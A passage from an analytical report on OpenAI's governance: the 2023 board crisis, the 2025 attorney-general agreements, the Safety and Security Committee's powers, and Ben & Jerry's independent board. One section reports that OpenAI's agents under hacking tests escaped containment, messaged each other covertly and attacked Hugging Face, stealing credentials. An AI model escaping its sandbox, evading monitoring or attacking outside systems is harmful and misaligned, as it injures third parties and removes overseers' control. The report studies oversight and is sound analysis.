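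The accounts conflict most over safety. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one. Schizer, assuming the lawyers could prove this, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley also connected the board's doubts about its oversight to the rising stakes for AI safety. WilmerHale's finding is compatible with much of this, because directors can dismiss a chief executive out of distrust, without fearing any particular product, and still want reliable information mainly to oversee safety. The claim that OpenAI's board acted to stop a dangerous model has much less support.

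The accounts also differ on how carefully the board proceeded. The board announced that the dismissal followed "a deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that they had rushed.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

Nobody outside the board had the legal power to reverse the decision or remove the directors who made it. The directors gave up their seats because keeping them might have meant overseeing an almost empty company. Investors probably could not have forced the reversal alone, since the board resisted them from Friday to Monday and appointed a second interim chief executive. It reversed its decision about a day after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

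The employees had a great deal of money at risk. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate is about $32 million per employee, and the pending share sale would have turned some of their equity into cash. Many were also loyal to Altman. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman, promising to resign.

But the 747 signatures are poor evidence of what each person wanted, because once a walkout looked likely, signing made sense for people with quite different opinions of Altman. According to Sarkari Forms' account of her testimony, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Employees with doubts about Altman also had little to gain from staying behind while everyone else left.

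OpenAI could have reduced the financial pressure by paying more in cash or by having a third party guarantee the share sale regardless of who ran the company. Both options would have been expensive, and they would not have addressed employees' loyalty. The company also could not have used contracts to stop employees from joining a competitor, because California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. A board in this position has to persuade staff to stay, which is difficult if it won't tell them why it acted.

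OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft made the threat to leave easier to carry out. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so employees who moved there could have continued much the same work. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that when Musk's lawyers asked Nadella about his influence, he said the technology would not simply disappear if OpenAI collapsed. Microsoft's veto under the 2019 terms may also have mattered. Sutskever testified that the directors held a brief call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had proposed it, and said it failed over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Even without those obstacles, Microsoft could have blocked the merger.

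Microsoft also helped to screen the new directors. In texts with Altman on November 21, its executives rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he objected to their ties to competitors, that Altman had started the discussion, and that the board could have ignored his objections. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers too risky, but Summers joined the board.

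There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power. A second supplier of computing power and a narrower licence for Microsoft would have weakened Microsoft's position, but Nadella said he feared that the staff would go to a competitor, and Google or Musk's xAI could have hired many of them. OpenAI may also have been unable to get such terms when it was raising money in 2019. Microsoft had nearly walked away the year before, and Sutskever told the jury that without funding "there is no big computer".

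The directors could have prepared much better. They gave Murati, their chosen successor, less than a day's notice and apparently did not make sure she would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" afterwards and never told her team that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal. Murati told Altman by text that the directors had explained all their reasons to her, yet Nadella said he never got a specific explanation. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, and blamed the haste on the board's inexperience.

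The directors' statements may have made things worse. When executives warned them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Sutskever recalled, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible reading of the charter, because the mission was to benefit humanity and the company was only a means to that end, but it was a disastrous answer to give people about to lose their jobs and most of their savings. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was sure that this was not such a case.

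A written procedure for removing a chief executive would have addressed more of these problems than any change in ownership. The board could have suspended Altman on full pay, appointed outside investigators, and named a successor who had agreed to explain the decision to staff and the main investor. The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Sutskever thought Altman would find a way to make their discussions "disappear" if he were warned. Suspension would have reduced that risk while the investigators worked. Instead, the inquiry began three weeks after the dismissal, under a new board.

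The board may have stayed silent partly because it lacked solid evidence. The outside directors relied heavily on Sutskever's memo, which relied on Murati, who by Monday was leading the staff letter. They had few ways to check the memo discreetly. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed", and Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to GeekWire. A board with its own staff and lawyer, a right to advance notice of major releases, and regular private meetings with executives might have acted earlier and with better evidence. In March 2024, the new board created an anonymous hotline for employees, which would have helped.

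But better information alone can't solve the problem, because the directors did not share much of what they already had. Sutskever also named possible witnesses in his memo and was not aware that anyone had contacted them.

### What the board's power could reach

In Bovens's terms, the board was a forum that judged the chief executive and imposed the most severe consequence available to it. It had real power, and three of the four directors who used it had no financial stake, but it failed the test of use because the decision lasted only four days. The directors had legal control of the entity and its senior posts, but not of the employees, who could leave, or of the technology that Microsoft was already entitled to use. Any body that can replace directors or executives has the same weakness when a company's value depends on a few hundred people whom competitors are eager to hire.

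The board made modest gains. Altman accepted an investigation and stayed off the board for more than three months, and D'Angelo remained a director. But the directors had set out to remove Altman permanently, and Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that they achieved the opposite of their aim.

The weaknesses all occurred together, so this one crisis cannot show which was decisive. A well-prepared board might have kept enough staff to survive, or it might have lost after two weeks instead of four days. The outcome also does not establish whether Altman deserved to be dismissed, because employees were judging the board's explanation and their own prospects as much as his honesty.

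Dismissing a popular chief executive is also an unusually hard power for a board to use, because employees have to accept a stranger in place of a leader they know and may lose a great deal themselves. Delaying one model leaves their jobs, equity and leader in place, and the board can give a reason that engineers can check. OpenAI's 2025 agreements give the Safety and Security Committee the narrower power to delay a model, so the events of 2023 are only a rough guide to whether its decisions would stand.

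## OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two state attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI made about 20 promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would not oppose the company's restructuring. One promise was that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would keep the authority it has had over the release of new models since September 2024.

### Why two states had a say

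OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general enforce the rule that a charity's directors cannot simply hand its property to investors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the legal basis for the state's role. Attorney General Rob Bonta supervises charitable assets in California, even when they belong to a nonprofit from another state. OpenAI's founders set up the nonprofit in Delaware but ran it from San Francisco, so it answered to both states.

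Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes them as "all of humanity".

### From the first proposal to the settlement

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its nonprofit from its business. A new PBC would run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund projects in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI employees that campaigned against the plan, explained in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority stockholder.

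Jennings had opened a review that October, after news of the plan emerged. In January 2025 Bonta asked how OpenAI would transfer assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). In a letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI (2025) argued that its structure had evolved to serve the same mission while it faced intense competition from companies focused on private gain. It wanted a structure that would help it raise money and keep staff.

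Opponents disagreed about what should happen instead. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told both attorneys general that the nonprofit had become "little more than a rubber stamp" and should be dissolved, with its assets going to charitable uses. *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* likewise asked Bonta to move the assets to independent nonprofits. Not For Private Gain called for the nonprofit to keep control of the business. The choice depended on whether the nonprofit's board would ever use that control after losing its 2023 fight with Altman and most of its members.

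OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would control the new PBC. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings then hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the revised plan. The restructuring closed on October 28.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. In exchange it received a 26% stake in the public benefit corporation, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant to receive more shares later. Press reports in January had put the planned stake at about $30 billion. In Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Outsiders can't determine whether he is right, because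 OpenAI has not disclosed the final caps or the full terms of the warrant. The nonprofit also lost its special right to govern artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI had previously kept out of Microsoft's licence.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Bonta's office signed the memorandum on October 27, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two documents, Delaware's terms closely match California's, except for those about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California.

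The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of stock called Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting shares of the same name). While it holds these shares, the Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

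The PBC's corporate charter also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If every share has an equal vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the other stockholders would need about 90% of the remaining stock, including Microsoft's. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. This makes it difficult to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes, although later share sales will dilute its stake.

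On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not losses to stockholders. Financial concerns can still affect these decisions indirectly, because OpenAI needs revenue to pay for its research and a director could sincerely argue that a costly delay would harm the mission. OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security". Lobbying probably doesn't count, and directors could argue either way about a military contract.

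The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a model's release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over PBC actions on safety and security.

PBC executives must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material reduction in Class N rights, or a move out of California. The 21 days do not start if the notice leaves out material facts. The Foundation pays for any experts the attorney general hires to review a notice.

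| Promise | Where OpenAI made it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors | PBC charter and both agreements | The rule and the directors' names |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | PBC charter and both agreements | The rule, but not directors' reasoning |
| The SSC approves safety and security actions | A contract promised in both agreements | Neither the contract nor its scope |
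| The SSC can halt a release | A 2024 board resolution and both agreements | The general power, but not the resolution |
| Most PBC directors are independent | Both agreements | Their names, but not how the board judges independence |
| The PBC reports on its mission every year | Both agreements | The report, once OpenAI publishes it |

### Which promises a court could enforce

Either party can take a dispute over the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. The only party on OpenAI's side is the nonprofit, which must use its control of the PBC to fulfill promises such as the annual report. Customers, employees and donors are not parties and have no evident right to enforce the agreement.

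The memorandum sets no fines. If OpenAI failed to publish its report, Bonta could ask a judge to order publication, but OpenAI would have lost little by waiting. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had given his office accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had hidden something important, he could presumably challenge the restructuring. A judge would probably be reluctant to undo it now, since OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026.

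The attorneys general also keep their usual powers over charities, which may matter more. Not For Private Gain explains that the attorneys general can in principle intervene if the Foundation keeps PBC directors who undermine the mission, or if the SSC lets a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. No public official oversees Anthropic's trustees or an ordinary PBC's directors in this way.

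Some of the terms are too loose to enforce. OpenAI must "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which almost any measure would satisfy. The PBC must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its corporate charter. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and help it instead. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the corporate charter, and OpenAI did not put it there.

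The SSC has less protection than it first seems to. Under the memorandum, the committee "will continue to have" its authority, but the same paragraph requires advance notice to Bonta of any material change to that authority, which implies that the Foundation can make such changes. The paragraph sets no minimum notice period and gives Bonta no veto. To block a change, he would have to persuade a court that weakening the committee broke OpenAI's promise or the directors' duty to the charity.

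Bonta's office had interests besides the charity's. The memorandum opens with passages about jobs and tax revenue, and its first term commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California. Bonta listed that commitment among his achievements in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025). An official who has bargained to keep a company in the state may hesitate to use powers that could drive it away, although Bonta sued OpenAI a year later.

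### Nine shared directors

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI says sharing directors avoids "fragmented governance". Shared directors learn far more about the business than outsiders would, and the 2023 board suffered from knowing too little. But the same nine people make decisions as PBC directors and then judge those decisions as Foundation directors. To address this, the memorandum provides for annual training on their duties, given partly by the PBC's own compliance chief.

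Six of the ten people on the Foundation's board in early September also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead Nubank and BNY, two banks that are OpenAI customers. Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies.

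The Foundation gains if OpenAI grows. By September its stake was worth perhaps $190 billion, and its warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. The directors would not profit personally, because the money would go to charity, but they could still think that delaying a model would mean less money for medical research.

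Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the SSC and by agreement may not sit on the PBC's board. He attends the board's meetings without a vote and receives all the safety information its directors receive. This stops the directors from withholding that information from him, but it would not help if executives or engineers failed to inform the directors. Until September 2026, every other member of the committee sat on both boards.

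OpenAI had a year to appoint a second Foundation director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the PBC's board. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC, with only an observer role at the PBC. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreements, accepts that this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum.

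The California memorandum calls for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board. This most naturally means that one of the directors then in office would leave the PBC's board, and OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation. Instead, OpenAI added a new person. Delaware's version calls only for two directors who are not on the PBC's board, which OpenAI now has. But the number of shared directors has risen from seven to nine since the restructuring, so OpenAI met its deadline without making the boards much more separate.

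Christiano is still a substantial addition. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, was an early trustee at Anthropic, and has tested advanced models for the US government. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Few companies appoint a director who has recently criticized them in this way. He remains a government adviser but has withdrawn from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in that role, so the SSC has gained a specialist while the government's own testing has been somewhat weakened.

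### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release, leaves the decision to management. Under the April 2025 version, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The SSC oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

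The memorandum's phrase "effective approval right" suggests that the SSC must approve each model before its release, but the contract that would settle the point is unpublished. If the SSC may only intervene, OpenAI could release a model that the committee never hears about.

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026 is the best evidence of how the committee works in practice. He said it had formally requested delays twice, and had held up other models by asking for more data "prior to final review". He recalled no pushback. So the committee appears to review models before release, and OpenAI has waited when asked. No comparable evidence exists for Anthropic's trust.

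The testimony leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee. OpenAI has not said which models were delayed, for how long or why. Some of the delays may predate the 2025 agreements, since the committee already had this power. The absence of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for a delay that hurt the company.

OpenAI is also bound by a weaker document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with California and European rules. According to Not For Private Gain, breaking this framework can cost OpenAI up to $1 million per violation under California law. But it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models in use inside the company. OpenAI therefore risks less by violating the Preparedness Framework, even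 though its rules are stricter.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models when its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped their test environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. About a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

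Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of warnings from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the company's hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, without the system that monitors models' reasoning.

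A power to halt releases could not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The SSC's authority also covers "model development and deployment", so it could probably have ordered the tests to stop, but only if it knew about them. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the SSC would oversee the investigation afterwards.

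The committee may also lack the means to find such problems. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation can demand staff and resources from the PBC free of charge, and its own board has the final word on what it reasonably needs, so the directors could easily fix a shortage of staff if they saw one. Taylor testified in May that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit has a veto over safety decisions.

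### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI interrupted its work twice after the attack. On August 18 it announced a pause in some training and testing because its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. The paused work could resume once OpenAI had moved it to more secure systems, and the largest training run restarted on August 28. The framework was supposed to specify safeguards for critical models before OpenAI built one. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had still not added them when it confirmed Astra's rating in September.

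The second pause covered the training of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI announced it on September 25 and ended it on October 1, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which summarises the state's later complaint.

These pauses presumably slowed OpenAI in a close race, but the August pause was at least partly to fix security weaknesses the company had already found. No public evidence shows that the SSC ordered, approved or asked to extend either pause. The pauses are no better evidence of outside control than the delay Dario Amodei announced at Anthropic, which also came from management.

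### The coalition's assessment

In its September assessment, the Not For Private Gain coalition graded OpenAI on 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation adequate resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. Of the other four, OpenAI had partly met one, two were not yet due, and the coalition could not judge the last.

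The eight presumptions cover matters such as the SSC's contract and the meetings with attorneys general. Even lawyers who had followed the restructuring closely could only assume that OpenAI was keeping its word on these matters. The evidence on the mission-only rule is also indirect. The July attack does not prove that directors put profit first, because a company can neglect monitoring through carelessness or optimism. The coalition's position may also affect its judgment, since Tyler Whitmer, one of its authors, is now a lawyer for nonprofits that are suing OpenAI.

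OpenAI generally answers such criticism by calling its structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It resolved one of the coalition's specific complaints by appointing Christiano. The annual report would be the natural place to answer the rest, but OpenAI had not published one by the time of the assessment. The first was due around the end of October.

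### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. Headwaters Wire reports that these include the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data.

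The lawsuit does not appear to rely on the memorandum. Bonta brought it under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He could have brought the same claims without the 2025 agreements, even against a developer with no charitable purpose. Charity law might still enter the case, because an unlawful practice can include a breach of another law.

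The state has good reasons to prefer this route. Under charity law, it might have to show what the Foundation's directors knew and why they acted, while misleading statements to the public are easier to prove. The Unfair Competition Law also carries penalties, which the memorandum lacks. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 together. Counting each person misled could produce a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Binding orders to change how OpenAI works, which the state is also seeking, would probably matter most.

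Any penalty the Foundation paid as a defendant would come from money meant for the public that Bonta is trying to protect.

The complaint also suggests that the memorandum's information rights have worked poorly. Executives were supposed to meet Bonta's office every quarter and provide timely information about OpenAI's operations, yet Bonta had to issue a subpoena on September 30. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the incidents, according to Xinhua. Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state says it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI may dispute that, and the meetings may have covered other subjects. But if Bonta had been well informed about the company, he probably would not have had to fight for a list of incidents.

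### Private lawsuits

Elon Musk sued to enforce OpenAI's original purpose, arguing that OpenAI had deceived him by taking his donations and then abandoning its nonprofit mission. In May 2026, the jury found that he had waited too long to sue (The Sacramento Bee, 2026). Because the verdict was about timing, it does not settle whether OpenAI broke a promise to Musk, or whether a donor who sued sooner could have won.

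It is still discouraging for anyone who hopes private lawsuits will protect a charitable purpose. Musk was a founding donor with vast wealth and a rival AI company, and few other people have a comparable claim. He also could not rely on the state's support. Bonta, whom Musk had named in the case, asked to be dismissed from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). The lawsuit's main benefit to the public was the evidence it produced, including Kolter's account of the SSC.

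Other private plaintiffs now avoid charity law. On November 12, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. They are using the same statute as Bonta, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property. That may be difficult for these groups because their complaint is mainly about danger to the public.

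### A listing, and requests to reopen the deal

OpenAI has taken the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported its preliminary filing on June 8. According to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*, the company announced the filing because it expected a leak, and it had not decided on timing. In August its finance chief told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

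Critics want Bonta to revisit the agreement first. In May, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to review whether the Foundation's governance protects them from conflicts of interest. It cited texts between Altman and Microsoft executives about choosing directors. Later that month, it asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip maker Cerebras and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. Any withholding would matter because Bonta's promise in the memorandum not to object depends on OpenAI having disclosed all the material facts.

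OpenAI would have to give the 21-day notice of a listing only if it involved a change of control, a new mission, a material cut to the Foundation's Class N rights or a move out of California, so an ordinary share sale would not by itself require notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive a listing. The Foundation's directors could agree to weaken either, and the attorneys general would then have to decide whether to go to court.

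## Ben & Jerry's independent board, and the case against mission guardians

Most critics of OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust fear that they will do too little to restrain the companies. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that such bodies may also do too much. The two Harvard legal scholars write about "mission guardians", people who can override investors to protect a company's stated purpose. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with outside investors and a mission likely to conflict sharply with profit. Besides OpenAI and Anthropic, there is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which has the longest record. (Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

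### A board that chose its own members

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and became known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 the company's stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it. To close the deal, Unilever agreed to give independent directors nine of the 11 seats on Ben & Jerry's board. These directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove an independent director.

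The purchase agreements divided power by subject. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The independent board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways that a majority reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand's integrity. A decision about where to sell ice cream could fall under either Unilever's authority or the board's.

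For about two decades, the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board said in its own later lawsuit that it objected in 2008 to closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped the plan. If this account is accurate, the board opposed a cost-saving measure and won. Nobody has produced a comparable example for Anthropic's trustees.

### The dispute over Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, both within Israel's 1967 borders and in territory Israel controls beyond them. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in that territory. An amendment to the licence excluded the territory that October, but Zinger kept selling there. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell in some places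 while selling elsewhere in the country.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The statement added that the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The directors had enough influence to start an international dispute, but they could not stop the chief executive from adding this promise to the statement on the company's website. The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

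It is also unclear whether the directors had the authority to make the decision. Fried and Reiter say they did not, because the historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to bovine growth hormone, and the company's articles describe the mission as "nonpartisan". But the articles also mention eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", which the directors could cite in their favour.

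The US State Department criticised the boycott movement, and Republican senators urged Unilever to reverse the decision. At least half a dozen states with laws against boycotting Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued in the US, other plaintiffs filed two class actions in Israel, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott.

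Zinger was about to lose his licence when Unilever settled with him in June 2022. The settlement gave him permanent ownership of the business in Israel and the disputed territory, along with the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. The board sued Unilever a week later, after the sale had closed. A federal judge refused an injunction that August, and the two sides settled in December without a ruling on who had been entitled to decide.

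The settlement led to more disputes. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, though it could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. It later promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or on direct help for the farmers who grow them. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. The board sued again that November, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and suppressing the board's statements about Israel. Unilever denied the accusations. In 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

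By the end of 2025 Unilever had separated its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum. Magnum soon changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to impose a retroactive nine-year limit on service, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees. Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would choose the other independent directors. The former directors asked the court to let them challenge the bylaw changes, and their lawsuit was still open in May 2026.

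### How much the boycott cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of stock market value in a very short period around the announcement, but the boycott may have caused little of the loss. Their source is a press report that Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6%, or about $9 billion for a company worth about $150 billion. The report appeared three days after the announcement, when Unilever published disappointing results, and its headline gives rising commodity prices as the cause. Fried and Reiter mention the results but still count the lost billions among the costs of the dispute.

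Gioino gives a larger figure in *Fortune*, a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Those months included more bad news about costs and, in January 2022, the disclosure of Unilever's unpopular attempt to buy the drug company GSK's consumer health business. The Reuters headline on Jope's later decision to retire mentioned the "GSK debacle" and Peltz's arrival, but not ice cream. By Gioino's figures, state pension funds sold less than $1 billion of holdings, under 1% of the company's value.

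Unilever certainly paid legal fees and lost management time and goodwill because of the boycott. A researcher could estimate the boycott's effect on the share price by comparing Unilever with similar companies in the days between the announcement and the results. Fried and Reiter's argument requires only that the directors imposed substantial costs they did not bear, so it does not depend on the size of that effect.

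### The argument in steps

Their reasoning can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A social mission has no agreed measure of success, so a company cannot reward guardians for advancing it as it rewards executives for profit.
2. Guardians with no money at stake lose little when their decisions are expensive.
3. Guardians who choose their own successors can stay in office after a bad decision.
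4. Over decades, the guardians and the controversies they face change in ways that nobody can predict at the start.
5. Guardians will therefore sometimes do serious harm to investors, and in some of these cases they will defeat their own mission as well.

Fried and Reiter call this combination of harms "double trouble". They do not claim it is inevitable, and they accept the more common worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure.

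The premises support the claim about investors well. The claim about the mission needs another premise, that other people can undo what the guardians have done. Unilever could sell the Israeli business without the board's consent, and OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave. In both cases the guardians could start a fight but lacked the power to win it. One remedy is to make guardians easier to remove, and another is to make them harder to bypass. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, favors the second. It blames an unchecked parent company for Ben & Jerry's troubles and argues that parent companies should owe something like fiduciary duties to subsidiaries with a public purpose.

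The mission partly succeeded at Ben & Jerry's. The company no longer profits from sales in Israel, Zinger did not get the English trademarks, and the board won money for causes it supported. Fried and Reiter treat that money as gained through hold-up power, though the directors presumably saw it as part of the mission. But the ice cream is still sold where the directors wanted to stop selling it, and the directors have lost their seats.

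Magnum's actions also cast doubt on the third premise, since the parent may have been able to remove the directors all along. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the change is in dispute, and that Unilever acted as if it could not remove the directors for more than four years while the damage occurred. The reply is reasonable, but it means the case shows what happens when an owner believes it cannot remove guardians, whether or not the documents allow it to.

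The OpenAI example is less clear, because people involved in the 2023 crisis still disagree about how much concern about safety motivated the board. Fried told Gioino that safety at OpenAI seemed worse afterwards because the directors and several leading researchers who cared most about it had left. That is plausible, though some of the researchers left many months later and may have had other reasons.

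Two of the three companies with insulated guardians have had a crisis, Ben & Jerry's once in about 25 years and OpenAI once in nearly eight. If crises came at random at that combined rate, a company would have about an 83% chance of going three years without one. Anthropic's three years without a crisis are therefore only weak evidence that its design is safer.

### Should investors be able to end the trust?

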